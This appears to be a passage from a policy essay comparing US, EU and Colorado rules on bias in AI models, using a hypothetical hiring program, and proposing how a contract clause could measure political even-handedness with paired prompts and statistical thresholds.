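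Some rules could require a model to give inaccurate estimates. Suppose 90% of borrowers in one group repay their loans and 80% in another do, and a model estimates both figures correctly. A law that required the same average estimate for both groups would make the model wrong about at least one of them. The same conflict between base rates and equal outcomes arose over COMPAS.

Colorado's law required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, not equal estimates. A lender can often reduce a difference in outcomes without falsifying any estimate. For example, it might drop a question that excludes many applicants from one group but barely improves the predictions. If the old data reflected prejudice, for instance because managers had underrated women, correcting them would make the model more accurate. The complaint is therefore strong against a duty to equalise predictions but much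 weaker against a duty to look for avoidable differences.

The Justice Department's other argument, in the passage of its complaint that Proskauer quotes, is that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes effectively makes developers use race, sex and religion when they build their models. This argument doesn't depend on the outputs being false. Developers do need such information to test for differences between groups. Using it to check a model is less objectionable than using it to decide about individuals, but a strict enough duty could push developers from checking models to deciding about individuals.

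### One hiring program under four texts

A hypothetical program uses a language model to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. It recommends 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. The developer finds that the model marks people down for career breaks, which more of the women have taken, although breaks don't predict how well people do the job. The developer could tell the model to ignore career breaks, which would raise the women's rate to 28%, or tell it to recommend men and women at exactly the same rate.

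| Text | No correction | Ignore career breaks | Force equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order's neutrality principle | Probably complies, since nobody intended the difference | Probably complies, but an official could call it DEI | Probably breaches it, unless users can readily see the rule |
| Energy Department's clause | Probably fails a test for demographic bias | Probably complies | Uncertain |
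| EU AI Act | Provider has to act on the bias | Probably complies | May itself be unlawful discrimination |
| Colorado's original law | Probably breaches the duty of care | Probably complies | May itself be unlawful discrimination |

The uncorrected program could meet the executive order's neutrality principle while breaching the European and original Colorado rules. Forcing equal rates would remove the difference in outcomes but could breach the order, which classifies "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as DEI. The Energy Department's clause, written to carry out the order, would probably require the developer to correct a difference that the order's neutrality principle does not cover.

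Most of these texts leave room for the middle option, so a developer can often satisfy several governments at once. But vague wording creates a risk. Baker Botts warned that officials might treat the demographic testing some states require as prohibited ideological content, because GSA's draft gave no standard for distinguishing the two. Colorado's new law avoids this conflict by requiring disclosure, but a rejected applicant still can't tell from the notice that the program recommends fewer women.

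### The case for each approach

A government is entitled to decide what it buys, and an agency that answers the public's questions shouldn't use a chatbot that campaigns for a party. The American approach deals with this directly and leaves other customers free to choose a chatbot with a political character. Because it relies on documents, it also avoids imposing one official test of neutrality on every model. But officials keep a lot of discretion, and the administration that interprets "ideological" belongs to one of the parties.

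Anti-discrimination rules suit decisions about people better. Someone who loses a job offer to a biased program suffers the same loss whether or not the bias was deliberate, and testers can count offers more easily than they can judge an essay. But these rules can't do much about a chatbot that gives everyone the same slanted account of the rent cap. A country could reasonably adopt both kinds of rule if each made clear which meaning of bias it used.

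### What a testable clause would specify

None of the federal texts sets a numerical threshold for a model to meet. A clause would first have to state what it tests before a vendor could know whether it complies. For example, "The model will not favour any viewpoint" could refer to open answers, requested speeches or forced choices. The clause would also have to specify the model's version, system prompt and search settings, since the replication of the *Washington Post*'s test showed how much instructions can change the result.

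For equal treatment, a clause might use n pairs of opposing requests. Graders would count the pairs in which the left's request got the clearly better answer (L) and those in which the right's did (R). The measure would be

d = (L − R) / n

If a model favoured the left in 80 of 1,000 pairs and the right in 40, d would be 4 percentage points, give or take about 2 for chance. The model would pass under a rule that allowed a difference of 5 points but fail under one that allowed 1 point. With the same proportions in only 100 pairs, the margin would be about 7 points, too wide to tell whether the model met either limit. A clause therefore needs a limit, a minimum number of pairs and a rule for borderline results. Unlike Anthropic's even-handedness score, this measure shows which side benefits. But a model that favoured each side equally often would score zero, however often it did so, so the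 clause should limit L + R too.

Truth-seeking needs a different test, using factual questions whose answers specialists have agreed on beforehand. Half the answers should be awkward for one side and half for the other. The clause should put accuracy first when the two duties conflict. A ban on intentional slant would need other evidence, such as developers' instructions to raters or their reasons for removing data. If a contractor can't get those records from the developer, the clause has to apply the ban to the developer or omit it.

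Someone must also choose the sides and the graders, and in a government contract the governing party has an interest in the choice. A panel with equal numbers from each main party would be more credible than graders chosen by the agency alone, though smaller parties would still have reason to object. Whether to keep the test secret is a harder question, because developers can train a model to pass questions they have seen, but a vendor can't prepare for or contest a test that stays secret. The government could publish the scoring rules and some sample questions in advance, then release the full test after each round and write a new one for the next.
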